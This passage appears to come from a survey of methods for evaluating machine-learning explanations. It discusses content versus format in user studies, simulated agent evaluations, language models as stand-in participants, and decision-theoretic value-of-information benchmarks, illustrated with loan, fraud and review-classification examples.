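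A designer can also fill some cells only by changing the content. Suppose the bank's counterfactual says that the model would have approved the applicant with two missed payments and less debt. A bar chart of this might have one bar for each change, with its length showing how far that change moves the score. The lengths are new information, so only the chart group would know which change mattered more. To keep the content the same, the bank could add those numbers to the sentence, or it could replace the bars with number lines that mark the old and new values, as VanNostrand and colleagues did.

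If no equivalent version exists, as with the example photographs and heatmaps discussed earlier, no experiment can test the missing combination of content and format, and the researcher has to narrow the claim. A study can still estimate the effects of layout, size or order separately for photographs and for heatmaps.

### When the average effect of format is zero

Even a study that tests every combination of content and format can mislead readers who look only at its main effects. In *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (2024), Łajewska, Spina and colleagues asked 160 Mechanical Turk workers to rate a search assistant's short answers to ten questions. The explanations covered an answer's source, the system's confidence in it and its possible limitations, so they were meant to help people judge the answer and did not describe how a model had produced it.

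Workers saw either good or flawed answers, with either accurate or noisy explanations. A noisy explanation cited a source that did not support the answer, reversed the confidence level, or warned of a limitation that did not apply. Confidence and limitations appeared either in sentences or as graphics. The graphics were bars like a phone's signal indicator and a warning message. Each of the eight combinations of answer quality, explanation quality and format had 16 workers. Two more groups saw answers without explanations.

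Among the eight groups with explanations, noise significantly lowered ratings of how useful the answers were, though the effect was small. Format had no detectable effect (p = 0.87), and Łajewska and colleagues suggest that it may not be critical in this setting. But they also report that people found answers more useful with graphics when the explanations were accurate, and with text when they were noisy. They report no test of this interaction, so the pattern may be due to chance. If it is real, format did matter, but its opposite effects cancelled out in the average.

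The effect of explanation quality is not entirely clear either. Good answers with accurate explanations had no notice about limitations, because there was nothing to warn about, while good answers with noisy explanations had an irrelevant one. The noisy version therefore gave workers more to read as well as worse information. The extra text could matter, because workers rated answers without explanations the most useful.

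The source looked the same in the text and graphics groups, yet format had a significant effect on workers' judgments of how well supported the answers were. Łajewska and colleagues suspect the wording of the question, which did not mention sources. Whatever the reason, this unexpected difference calls for some caution about their finding that people preferred to read limitations as text.

### Asking which factor matters more

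The size of a main effect depends on the versions that the researchers chose to compare, so these experiments cannot show whether content or format matters more in general. Content had the larger effect in VanNostrand and colleagues' study, while format had the larger effect in the cancer-risk study, according to the researchers. VanNostrand and colleagues' regions contained information that many of the questions called for and the points lacked, whereas their three displays were all tidy and used the same colours and order. If they had compared two regions of slightly different widths, and shown them in a clear table or an unlabelled chart, format would almost certainly have had the larger effect.

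A strong interaction makes the contest harder still to judge. Imagine that the bank gets these results:

| | Sentences | Bar chart |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer B | 70% | 60% |
| Explainer A | 60% | 70% |

Changing either the explainer or the display alone moves accuracy by 10 points, even though both main effects are exactly zero. An analyst who looked only at the main effects would wrongly tell the bank that neither matters. The bank should buy A if its software can show only charts, or B if it sends its explanations in letters.

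## Measuring the information in an explanation with a trained model

Some explanations, such as example photographs and heatmaps, can't be shown in the same format, so comparing their content requires a method other than a user study. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to measure content without participants. They train a small machine-learning model, called an agent, to answer the study's question from the information a participant would receive. The agent receives this information as numbers rather than on a screen, so colours and chart types can't affect its score.

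If an agent answers new cases more accurately with explainer A's output than with explainer B's, then A's output contains more information relevant to the question, or at least more that the agent can find. Chen and colleagues call these tests simulated evaluations, or SimEvals. They recommend using SimEvals to decide which explainers are worth testing in a user study, but say that SimEvals can't replace the study.

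### A loan application as a training example

Suppose the bank wants to know how much SHAP helps with forward simulation. A SimEval measures this by generating data, training the agent and then testing it.

The researcher generates the data by running the bank's model and SHAP on many applications and turning each one into a list of five feature values followed by five scores. The list for our applicant includes the four missed payments and ends with −21, +9, −6, +3 and +1. The researcher labels it with the right answer, "refused". A second dataset leaves out the scores and serves as the baseline without explanations.

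The researcher then trains a separate agent on each dataset. This step corresponds to the practice round of a user study, where participants learn from cases with known answers. The agent with SHAP scores can take a shortcut by adding them up. The base value is always 70 and the cutoff is 60, so the model refuses exactly those applicants whose scores total less than −10. The agent doesn't need to know the base value, because it can learn the −10 threshold from the labelled examples.

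Finally, the researcher tests both agents on new applications. If accuracy is 98% with SHAP scores and 85% without, the SHAP scores add 13 percentage points for this kind of agent on this task. Accuracy without them is still well above chance because the applications themselves are informative. With enough practice, an agent could learn the bank's whole model from applications alone, and the explanations would add nothing. A SimEval therefore measures how much an explanation helps a learner with limited practice, and most study participants have limited practice too.

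### Agents and people on three tasks

For forward simulation, Chen and colleagues compared their agents with the participants in an earlier experiment, reported in Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They predicted a classifier's outputs for film reviews or for census records, which it classified by whether the person earned more than $50,000. The students studied 16 examples with the classifier's outputs, predicted its outputs for new cases, studied the same examples again with explanations, and repeated the predictions. The classifier was wrong on half the cases, so students could not succeed just by working out the correct label.

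Chen and colleagues ran their own studies for the other two tasks, with 20 Mechanical Turk workers for each kind of explanation. The workers answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions without it. In the counterfactual reasoning task, they saw the height, length and price of a piece of furniture, and judged whether a greater length would raise the price. A different model priced each item, so neither agents nor people could succeed by memorising one model.

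In the data-bug task, they judged whether the ages of some high earners in a model's training data had been replaced with the average age, 38. Each question came with explanations of the model's predictions for 1,000 people.

The agents below learned from 16 examples in the first two tasks. The human figures have 95% intervals.

| Task | Explanation | Agent accuracy | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
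| Forward simulation | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% ± 8.8 |
| | Anchors | 89.2% | 75.8% ± 8.5 |
| | None | 82.3% | 70.7% ± 6.9 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% ± 12.4 |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% ± 6.1 |
| | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% ± 7.2 |
| | None | 55.6% | 48.6% ± 5.6 |
| Data bugs | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% ± 11.5 |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% ± 7.2 |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% ± 5.4 |
| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% ± 5.2 |

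Anchors explains an output with a rule, and when the rule holds, the model nearly always gives that output. A generalized additive model (GAM) adds up a separate curve for each feature, so it serves as its own explanation. The GAM rows therefore involve a different model as well as a different explanation.

In both of Chen and colleagues' own studies, the explanations that clearly helped the agents also helped people significantly. The best explainer depended on the task. Only LIME helped with furniture prices, while SHAP and the GAM were better for finding the data bug. LIME's advantage with furniture makes sense because it estimates how the output changes near the case being explained. SHAP doesn't estimate this, and the agent's near-chance accuracy with SHAP supports the "cannot tell" answer in the earlier quiz about the loan applicant's debt.

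The human results are imprecise. LIME's lead over no explanation on the furniture task was 21 points, but with 20 people in each group, the true figure could plausibly be between about 7 and 34.

The forward simulation comparison has worse problems. The human figures come from Hase and Bansal's results for census records, which pool the forward test with a counterfactual one. The intervals for LIME and Anchors are for the students' improvement over their first attempt, not their final accuracy. On the forward test alone, with both kinds of data combined, LIME's 5.7-point improvement in accuracy was not significant. Its 11-point improvement with the two tests pooled (p = 0.014) was the only significant result among ten comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

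### Explanations that contain the answer

The agents also had an advantage over the students, because Chen and colleagues gave them an explanation of every test case that included LIME's prediction. Hase and Bansal's LIME display shows the feature weights and the output that LIME's own linear approximation predicts for the case. This prediction usually matches the model's output, so it gives away the answer. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem by explaining only the study examples, not the test cases.

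They also report what happened when the agents received only LIME's weights:

| Training examples | 16 | 32 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME with its prediction | 94.2% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| LIME weights only | 86.3% | 90.8% | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| Anchors | 89.2% | 93.5% | 94.7% | 93.7% |
| No explanation | 82.3% | 83.7% | 85.7% | 88.7% |

Without the leaked answer, LIME does slightly worse than Anchors until the agents have 1,000 examples. Most of these differences are within the margins of error, so the two explainers are hard to rank. LIME's clear lead over Anchors, which Chen and colleagues present as agreement with the human study, depends on the leak.

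The agents found the answer because the explanation contained it. Researchers can use this to check a planned study, because an agent that scores close to 100% after a few examples may well have found the answer in the explanation, like the output in SHAP's waterfall plot. But SimEvals can't detect unfaithful explanations. An agent would still score well if an explainer revealed the right output but gave false reasons for it, so Chen and colleagues advise researchers to check faithfulness separately.

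### When the agent gains more than people do

LIME raised the agent's accuracy on the furniture task by 39 points after 16 examples, while people gained 21 points after 15 practice questions. The explanation evidently contained useful information that many participants failed to use, but the gap doesn't show why. The display may have made the information hard to see, or the participants may have lacked the skill, time or motivation to work out a rule from so few examples.

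Individual scores varied about twice as much with LIME as with the other explanations, and Chen and colleagues believe that many workers, though not all, learned to use it. Everyone in the LIME group saw the same table, so the table alone can't explain why only some succeeded. It may still have contributed, since a clearer design could have made the rule obvious to everyone.

In pilot studies by Chen and colleagues, the wording of the instructions misled several participants. The first version described a positive importance score as a sign that the measurement contributed to a high price. These participants took this to mean that a greater length would raise the price, and followed that rule instead of learning from the feedback. Chen and colleagues then shortened the description. A SimEval could not have revealed the problem, because the agent never reads the instructions.

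By design, the method does not cover presentation or cognitive biases. The paper suggests discounting an agent's accuracy when an explanation is complex, but gives no rule for how much.

The data-bug study shows that presentation is hard to leave out when people take part. An agent can process 1,000 explanations, but no worker would read them all, so Chen and colleagues drew a scatter plot for each attribute, with the attribute's value on one axis and its importance score on the other. The 67% that people scored with SHAP therefore applies to SHAP as shown in these plots.

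The plots also appear to contain less information than the agent received. Even a perfect reader couldn't match a dot in the age plot to the same person's dot in the education plot. Some of the 33-point gap between the agent and people could therefore come from missing content, as well as from the design of the plots or the workers' skill.

The size of a gap also depends on the room for improvement. Without an explanation, the forward simulation agent scored 82%, so an explanation could add at most 18 points. The students started at 71%, which left room for 29.

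### What a low score means

An agent that does well shows that the explanation contains the information, but an agent may do badly only because it failed to find it. On the furniture task, Chen and colleagues replaced their neural network with LightGBM, a method based on decision trees. After 16 examples with LIME, LightGBM scored 48%, compared with 94.5% for the network. After 64 examples, LightGBM scored 99.6%. A researcher who had tried only LightGBM with 16 examples would have rejected LIME, the best explainer.

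The agent's score also depends on how the researcher encodes the explanation. In the data-bug task with SHAP scores for 100 people, the agent scored 99.8% when the network processed each person separately and added up the results. When the network instead joined the results end to end, the agent scored 57.9% with the same content and amount of training data, and needed 4.5 times as much data to reach 99.5%. SimEvals remove the human display, but the agent's design creates a similar problem, because the same numbers can be much easier to learn from in one arrangement than in another. One way to try to avoid this dependence is to replace the trained agent with an ideal decision-maker.

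It is therefore sensible to try several kinds of agent and several amounts of training before concluding that an explanation is uninformative.

### Fraud analysts and their simulated counterparts

The most realistic test of SimEvals so far concerns credit card fraud. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, worked with three professional analysts who reviewed real transactions from an online retailer. The analysts saw 500 transactions under each condition and could approve, decline or escalate each one. The main outcome was the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lost:

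percent dollar regret = 1 − realised revenue / possible revenue

The explanations showed the six most important of 112 features, according to LIME or one of two attribution methods for tree-based models, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, later trained an agent for each condition on 1,000 transactions and tested it on the 500 that the analysts had seen. In both columns, lower is better, and the brackets give 90% intervals:

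| Shown with the transaction | Agent's regret | Analysts' regret |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud score only | 9.7% (4.7 to 12.7) | 9.2% (6.8 to 11.2) |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 7.1% (5.4 to 8.7) | 10.0% (8.1 to 11.9) |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 8.1% (5.2 to 10.5) | 9.7% (7.8 to 11.6) |
| Score and LIME | 10.3% (6.1 to 13.1) | 11.6% (8.7 to 14.5) |

Neither the agents nor the analysts did significantly better with any explainer than with the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues also tested explanations that named random or irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp, and found similar regret. The real explanations made analysts more confident, and two of the three slowed them down by about 15 seconds per transaction. The slowdown may be partly due to the order of the conditions, because TreeSHAP came first among the explanations and the random and irrelevant ones came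 last.

Martin and colleagues conclude that the original researchers could have learned from SimEvals that they should look for better explainers. That seems reasonable, but with intervals this wide, two null results are weak evidence that the agent and the analysts agree. The agent's regret was 2.6 points lower with TreeInterpreter than with the score alone, while the analysts' was 0.8 points higher. A study of this size could not rule out that the explanations contain useful information the analysts missed.

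The agents also did not decide as the analysts did, since their outputs predicted the analysts' decisions on individual transactions only about as well as the original fraud score did. Martin and colleagues argue that the agents didn't simply copy the fraud score, because they outperformed the fraud model in every condition. But the agent without explanations outperformed it too, so the improvement may have come from the transaction data.

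With the agents already built, Martin and colleagues could easily test a design that removed the transaction and left only the score and the explanation. Regret hardly changed with TreeInterpreter (7.2%) but rose to 9.7% with TreeSHAP and 15.2% with LIME. Only the increase with LIME was significant. Six well-chosen features might therefore save analysts from reading all 112, though no one has tested this on analysts.

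### Language models as simulated participants

Language models are a tempting substitute for participants because they can read the instructions and answer straight away, while a SimEvals agent has to learn each task from scratch. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) gave seven language models the questions from a study of causal and counterfactual explanations and reproduced most of that study's conclusions.

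In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) adapted five human studies for 14 language models that accept images. The models' rankings of the explanations had an average correlation of 0.65 with the original participants' rankings, where 1 means identical rankings. The models did best on explanations for film recommendations (0.76) and worst on suggestions for rejected loan applicants (0.51). Three of the studies compared only three conditions. A random ranking of three conditions has a one in six chance of matching the participants' ranking, so a perfect score on one of these studies is weak evidence of agreement.

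These tests mostly measure content. Kenny and colleagues wrote feature scores as text, and described a histogram where the original participants had seen a table. When the rankings agree despite such changes, the display probably had little effect on the human ranking, or the language models had already learned which kinds of explanation people tend to like.

Prior knowledge is a serious problem for this method. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, on test sets where each classifier was wrong half the time, so always giving the true label would score 50%. On several datasets, language models scored over 70% when they knew only the task and the names of the classes. They apparently shared many of the classifiers' mistakes without having seen any classifier outputs. Explanations usually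 improved their scores only slightly.

Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_1" prevents this shortcut but creates another. Poché and colleagues added a mock explanation that only named the class, such as "surgeon". It beat every real method of the same type because the language model could learn from it what "Class_1" stood for, even though it contained no information about how the classifier worked. They recommend including such a baseline in every test of this kind.

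Unlike a SimEvals agent, a language model responds to wording and layout. Poché and colleagues revised the prompts of an earlier method, *ConSim* (2025), by placing each explanation next to its example, describing importance values in words and asking one question at a time. Scores rose significantly for eight of the ten prompt types. A study with language models can therefore mix the effects of content and presentation, like a human study. A format that suits a language model also may not suit people.

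Some recent studies deliberately vary how explanations are displayed. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate explanations from the point of view of developers, managers and other users. The model rated text with a plot higher than text alone, but a plot can add content as well as change the display. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.69, though ratings are a poor guide to performance. Lukassen and colleagues had language models predict how changes to a case would affect a forecast. The models were right 53.3% of the time with SHAP scores and 57.9% with the same scores plus a written account, but the difference was not significant.

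*LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* (2026) comes closer to isolating the display by giving a language model either a chart or a written description of it. But the description lists the data values, so it may contain more information than a reader could get from the chart.

A language model could simulate the effects of a display only if it made the mistakes that people make. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) compared eight models with people on six tests of chart reading. The models did not necessarily fail on the questions that people found hard, and no model's pattern of answers came close to the human one. Newer models probably read charts better, but a model that read every chart perfectly would not help researchers find out which charts confuse people.

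## Comparing people with an ideal user of the same information

Instead of training an agent, researchers can use decision theory to compare people with the best result that anyone could get from the same information. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, used this comparison to judge charts. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, extended it to explanations, measuring an explanation's value by how much it improves decisions on a stated task.

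### States, actions and payoffs

The framework describes a task in four terms. The state is the relevant fact that the user doesn't yet know, such as whether an applicant would repay a loan. The action is what the user chooses, in this case whether to approve or refuse the loan. The utility is the payoff from each combination of action and state. The signal is whatever the user sees before choosing, which may include the application, the model's recommendation and an explanation.

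An ideal agent knows how often each signal goes with each state. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and then takes the action with the highest expected utility. This gives two reference points:

baseline: R(∅) = max_a E[u(a, s)]

benchmark: R(V) = E_v [ max_a E[u(a, s) | v] ]

Here u(a, s) is the utility of action a in state s, v is one value of the signal V, and ∅ means no signal. A signal lets the agent choose a different action for each v, when it would otherwise have to take the same action in every case. The value of information is the difference R(V) − R(∅).

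Suppose the bank earns $1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $5,000 on a default. It sorts 100 past borrowers by two facts from their applications:

| Group | Borrowers | Repaid | Defaulted | Profit from approving all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Few missed payments, low debt | 50 | 49 | 1 | $44,000 |
| 2. Few missed payments, high debt | 20 | 18 | 2 | $8,000 |
| 3. Many missed payments, low debt | 20 | 18 | 2 | $8,000 |
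| 4. Many missed payments, high debt | 10 | 5 | 5 | −$20,000 |

An agent that knows nothing about individual applicants does best by approving everyone, which earns $40,000, so the baseline is $400 per applicant. An agent that sees the applications refuses only group 4 and earns $60,000, so the benchmark is $600 per applicant. The $200 difference is the value of the information in an application.

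Information has value here only if it changes a decision. Group 2 defaults five times as often as group 1, but the bank should approve both, so telling them apart has no value. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) makes the same point about human expertise, which may improve predictions without changing the best action. Two explanations can therefore differ in content and still have the same value for a given task.

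### Why the ideal agent gains nothing from an explanation

Suppose the bank's model recommends refusing groups 2, 3 and 4. Its explanation names the feature that lowered the score most, which is debt for group 2 and missed payments for groups 3 and 4. It names no feature for group 1.

| What the ideal agent sees | Best average profit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $400 |
| Recommendation | $440 |
| Explanation | $520 |
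| Application | $600 |
| All three | $600 |

On its own, the explanation is worth $120, but it adds nothing to the application. Guo and colleagues prove that this holds for any explanation z that an explainer computes from the features x and the prediction ŷ:

R(x, ŷ, z) = R(x, ŷ)

The proof takes three steps:

1. Once x and ŷ are fixed, z has only one possible value. It is the same whether the applicant would repay or default.
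2. Evidence changes a belief only if it is more likely in one state than in another. Given x and ŷ, z is certain in every state, so by Bayes' rule p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ).
3. With the same beliefs, each action has the same expected utility as before. The agent takes the same action and earns the same amount.

Guo and colleagues derive this result from a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. Under the theorem, if someone can produce one signal from another without looking at the state, the first can't lead to better decisions than the second. For the same reason, the prediction is redundant if the agent already has all the model's inputs. LIME samples at random, so its output can vary for the same input, but the argument still holds as long as the randomness is independent of the state.

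On such a task, an explanation can help people only by making the information they already have easier to use. Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of user who might benefit. One perceives the features imprecisely, perhaps because reading them all is too much work, and the explanation highlights what matters. The other has accurate beliefs but chooses badly, and can use the explanation to check whether the prediction is trustworthy. Someone with no idea how the features or predictions relate to outcomes could not judge the explanation, and would benefit only if it contained direct information about the outcome.

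The value of an explanation therefore depends on what information its user already has. The explanation "Missed payments lowered the score most" is worth up to $120 to someone who knows nothing else about the applicant, but nothing to an ideal agent who has the application.

The perfect reader has only the information that participants get, while the ideal agent also knows the default rate for every kind of application. The perfect reader would learn something about lorikeets from three labelled photographs of them, but an ideal agent that already knows how every picture relates to every species would not. An explanation can therefore have zero value for the ideal agent and still have content for the participants.

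### When the proof does not apply

The user has to see every input the model receives. If the bank's staff had only a summary of each application, an explanation that mentioned debt could give even an ideal user a new fact. The explainer also can't draw on anything else that varies from case to case, such as a credit record the staff never see.

The framework requires a true answer, a user who is uncertain of it when deciding, and a utility function. It can't assess how satisfied people feel, for example, because there is no correct level of satisfaction. When people disagree about the payoffs, as doctors may about how much worse a missed disease is than a needless biopsy, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the value for many possible payoffs and reporting the lowest result.

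For text and images, researchers also have to estimate the probabilities the ideal agent is supposed to know. Most reviews or X-rays occur only once in the data, so an agent that memorised them would seem to know every answer. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar cases into clusters and treat each cluster as one signal. They choose the clustering with the best score among those that perform about as well on new cases as on the cases used for the estimate.

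The benchmark is the score of an agent that sees clusters, while participants usually see the full text. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that people may therefore be able to score above it. The ideal agent's score also depends on the clustering method, much as a SimEval depends on the choice of agent.

### Theoretical, human-complementary and behavioural value

Guo and colleagues define three values for researchers to estimate in turn:

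theoretical value = R(x) − R(∅)

human-complementary value = R(x) − R(a_H)

behavioural value = B(with explanation) − B(without explanation)

The theoretical value is the most anyone could gain by using the features well, which is $200 in the bank's case. It doesn't depend on the explanation, and shows only whether an explanation could help with the task. In the second formula, a_H is the decisions people make without the explanation. R(a_H) is what an ideal agent could earn by seeing only those decisions, so the human-complementary value measures the useful information people have not yet used. B is the average payoff people actually achieve, which must be measured in an experiment.

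Suppose the bank's staff refuse everyone with high debt (groups 2 and 4) and approve everyone else. They earn $520, and an ideal agent that saw only their decisions could do no better, so the human-complementary value is $80. If the agent also sees the explanations, it can distinguish the two refused groups. When the explanation for a refused applicant mentions debt, the applicant must be in group 2, and the agent approves the loan. When it mentions missed payments, the applicant is in group 4, and the agent refuses the loan. The agent now earns the full $600, so the explanations provide all of the $80 in human-complementary value.

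A second team refuses everyone with many missed payments (groups 3 and 4) and also earns $520. The explanation names missed payments for everyone they refused, so it can't separate group 3 from group 4 and adds nothing to their decisions. Although both teams have the same profit and the same explanation, only the first could learn anything from it. If the first team's profit rises to $550 when it sees the explanations, the behavioural value is $30 out of a possible $80.

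People may also know things that are missing from the data, such as how an applicant behaved in an interview. Guo and colleagues test for this by checking whether the ideal agent does better with both the features and the human decisions than with the features alone.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-agent Decision-making*, used the idea to build an explainer called ILIV-SHAP. Instead of dividing a prediction among the features, as SHAP does, it divides what the prediction adds to people's own decisions. In an online experiment, people who saw both kinds of scores improved more on their unaided decisions than people who saw only SHAP scores. The first group saw two explanations instead of one, so the extra display may have contributed to the difference.

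### Real and random heatmaps for fake reviews

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Half the reviews were fake. Each group had 80 workers, and each worker judged 20 reviews. A simple classifier was right 87% of the time, while people working alone scored 51.1%, about the same as guessing.

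One group saw a heatmap that coloured the ten words with the largest weights in the classifier, without showing which way each word pointed. Another saw two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake. A third saw a heatmap with randomly chosen words. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis gives these gains in accuracy:

| Explanation | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Two similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
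| Random heatmap | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

The random heatmap in the last row may have improved accuracy simply by persuading people to accept the classifier's label ("genuine" or "deceptive"), which was usually right. The gain therefore doesn't show that random colours help people detect lies. All three groups saw the label, and their gains are relative to people who saw it without an explanation. Lai and Tan report 61.9% accuracy with the label alone, 69.7% with similar reviews and 72.5% with heatmaps, which matches the reanalysis.

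People followed the label 78.7% of the time with the real heatmap and 73.4% with the random one, both significantly more often than with the label alone. In a yes-or-no task, people who follow the label in a share t of cases, regardless of whether it is right, will score 0.87t + 0.13(1 − t). This gives 71% for the real heatmap and 67% for the random one, slightly below the actual scores of 72.5% and about 69%. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from following the label more often, and little from spotting its mistakes.

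This makes the random heatmap much like a placebic explanation. Both heatmaps coloured the same number of words in the same interface, so the difference between them is the better estimate of the effect of content. That difference is about 3 points of accuracy, and the two intervals overlap heavily. The content did have some effect on behaviour, since people followed the label significantly more often with the real heatmap.

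In an earlier reanalysis, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) used a stricter baseline, the better of always following the AI and always following the human. Always following the classifier would have scored 87%, well above every group in the experiment. The heatmaps look useful when compared with the 50% expected from guessing, but people in every group lost accuracy by overruling the classifier. Guo, Wu and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI can do better together than either can alone.

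### Highlights on beer and book reviews

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) avoided this imbalance by choosing reviews on which the AI was 84% accurate, close to what people achieved alone. About 100 people in each group judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative. The comparison group saw the AI's label and its confidence, which gave the explanations a stronger baseline to improve on than in Lai and Tan's study.

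The explanations highlighted words or phrases in the review. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis found almost no gain from them:

| Highlighted text | Book reviews | Beer reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Words for the AI's label | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.02 to 0.00) |
| Words for both labels | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) | −0.02 (−0.03 to −0.01) |
| Words for both labels only if the AI was unsure | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.02 to 0.00) |
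| The same, with phrases chosen by a person | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) |

People who saw only the AI's label and confidence scored 89% on beer reviews, better than the AI alone or people without its help. Highlighting the words that supported the AI's label made people more accurate when the AI was right and, on the beer reviews, less accurate when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

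According to Guo and colleagues, the highlights contained almost nothing that people's own decisions lacked, except in one condition with book reviews. They argue that the framework would have predicted the failure. It fits the result, but the hotel reviews show a limit to such predictions. Random highlighting couldn't show people which words mattered, yet accuracy still rose by 7 points. An explanation with low human-complementary value gives people little information they weren't already using, but it may still change how often they follow the AI.

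### An audit with a language model as the judge

Guo and colleagues also applied the framework to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to rewrite another network's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature will match something people can recognise, such as insults.

They trained two text generators, one on toxic online comments and one on non-toxic ones. The judge saw a prompt and one generator's response to it, and had to decide whether that generator had been trained on toxic comments. The explanation listed the one to five most important features, with a short description of each. A language model, Qwen3-14B, wrote the descriptions and also acted as the judge in place of human participants.

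One or two features made no difference to the judge's average accuracy. Three raised it by 0.02 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.03), four by 0.03 (0.02 to 0.04) and five by 0.04 (0.03 to 0.05). For the ideal agent, the value of the list stopped rising after three features, so the fourth and fifth added almost no information. They still helped the language model, perhaps by restating what the first three had implied.

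The published prompts differ in more than the features, because only the version with features introduces the model as a security analyst. This difference probably didn't cause the gains, since the lists of one and two features came with the same introduction and produced no gains.

The proof also seems not to apply here. The state the agent must infer is which generator produced the text, and the features come from inside that generator. Two generators could write the same text with different internal activity, so the features could give new evidence even to an ideal agent that had the prompt and the text. The features may therefore be more useful to auditors than an explanation that someone could work out from the text. Only a study with people would show whether auditors can use them.

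### The objection to valuing an explanation in isolation

Guo and colleagues object to methods, including SimEvals, that judge an explanation's value by how accurately someone could answer from the information it conveys. In their view, a signal that reveals little about the case can still be very useful if it leads people to make better use of what they know.

In Lai and Tan's study, one group saw the classifier's label and a statement that the classifier was about 87% accurate. The statement was the same for every review, so on its own it could not help anyone tell a genuine review from a fake one. Yet this group scored 74.6%, higher than the group with heatmaps.

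The objection is strongest against tests that give an agent only the explanation. SimEvals usually also include the features of the case, so they can detect an explanation that is useful only in combination with them. They still leave out what only the user knows. For example, a loan officer who has met the applicant may benefit from a warning that the model is unreliable for people with short credit histories, while an agent that lacks the officer's knowledge of the applicant may have nothing better to rely on than the model.

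### What the gap between people and the benchmark contains

If the bank's benchmark is $600 per applicant and staff with explanations earn $550, they fall $50 short. The display, a lack of skill and a lack of effort may all contribute to this gap, as with SimEvals. The staff may also have long overestimated the risk of high debt, or may not have been told the default rates that the ideal agent knows. The $50 doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

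Researchers can split the gap by type of mistake. The 2024 reanalysis compared people with an ideal agent that had to follow the AI as often as they did. On law-school admission questions, another of Bansal and colleagues' tasks, people followed the AI a little too often, but this only slightly lowered their performance. Most of the gap came from following it on the wrong questions. This suggests that explanations should help people recognise the AI's mistakes rather than change how much people trust it overall, but the comparison doesn't show whether people missed those mistakes because of the display or because the questions were hard.

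Testing a second display of the same content helps to answer that. Suppose the staff saw sentences, and the bank randomly assigns another group to see the same information in a bar chart. The benchmark is still $600. Skill, habits and prior beliefs should be about equal in the two groups, so if the chart group earns $580, the change of display accounts for the extra $30. The chart may have helped partly by making people try harder, which is still an effect of presentation. The remaining $20 gap could come from the staff or from faults that both displays share.

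Wu and colleagues reanalysed an experiment of this kind by Kale and colleagues (2021). Participants saw the range of scores an imaginary sports team might get with and without a new player, and decided whether to pay for the player. Four kinds of chart showed the same information, so all had the same benchmark of $1.77 million in play money per decision, compared with a baseline of $1.57 million. When asked a related question about probabilities, participants distinguished the cases best with dots that each stood for an equal share of the possible scores. They did worst with an animation that showed one possible score after another, perhaps because they didn't watch it for long enough.

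Because people also stated probabilities, Wu and colleagues could distinguish between failing to notice a difference and noticing it but misusing it. They replaced each stated probability with the correct one for the cases in which people had given that answer. This raised the scores considerably, so people had learned more from the charts than their stated probabilities suggested.

Lai and Tan made a similar comparison by varying the wording. They falsely told everyone that the classifier was about 50% accurate, and added for some that it was "correct 5 out of 10 times". An ideal agent would treat the two statements alike. With the longer version, people followed the classifier's label about 10% less often and their accuracy was about 7% lower, because the clearer wording made a false claim more effective.

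Two displays can have the same benchmark but different content. In a study of bus arrival times that Wu and colleagues also reanalysed, one display showed only the average arrival time, while others showed the whole range of likely times. The displays had the same benchmark because each average in the experiment went with only one range, which the ideal agent could recall when it saw the average. Participants could not do this, so for them the fuller displays had more content.

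A clearer warning sign is a supposedly ideal user that scores differently on texts meant to carry the same information. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) had eight language models write up the same medical claims in their own words. Another language model then answered exam questions from each text, told once to reason by Bayes' rule and once to show human biases. The biased reader scored about 3 to 6 points lower than the Bayesian one with texts from the three smallest models, and about the same with the rest. Cheng and colleagues attribute these gaps to wording alone, but the Bayesian reader itself scored 94% with one model's texts and 75% with another's. An ideal user of the same information would have scored the same with both, so either some of the texts had lost information or the simulated reader was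 far from ideal.

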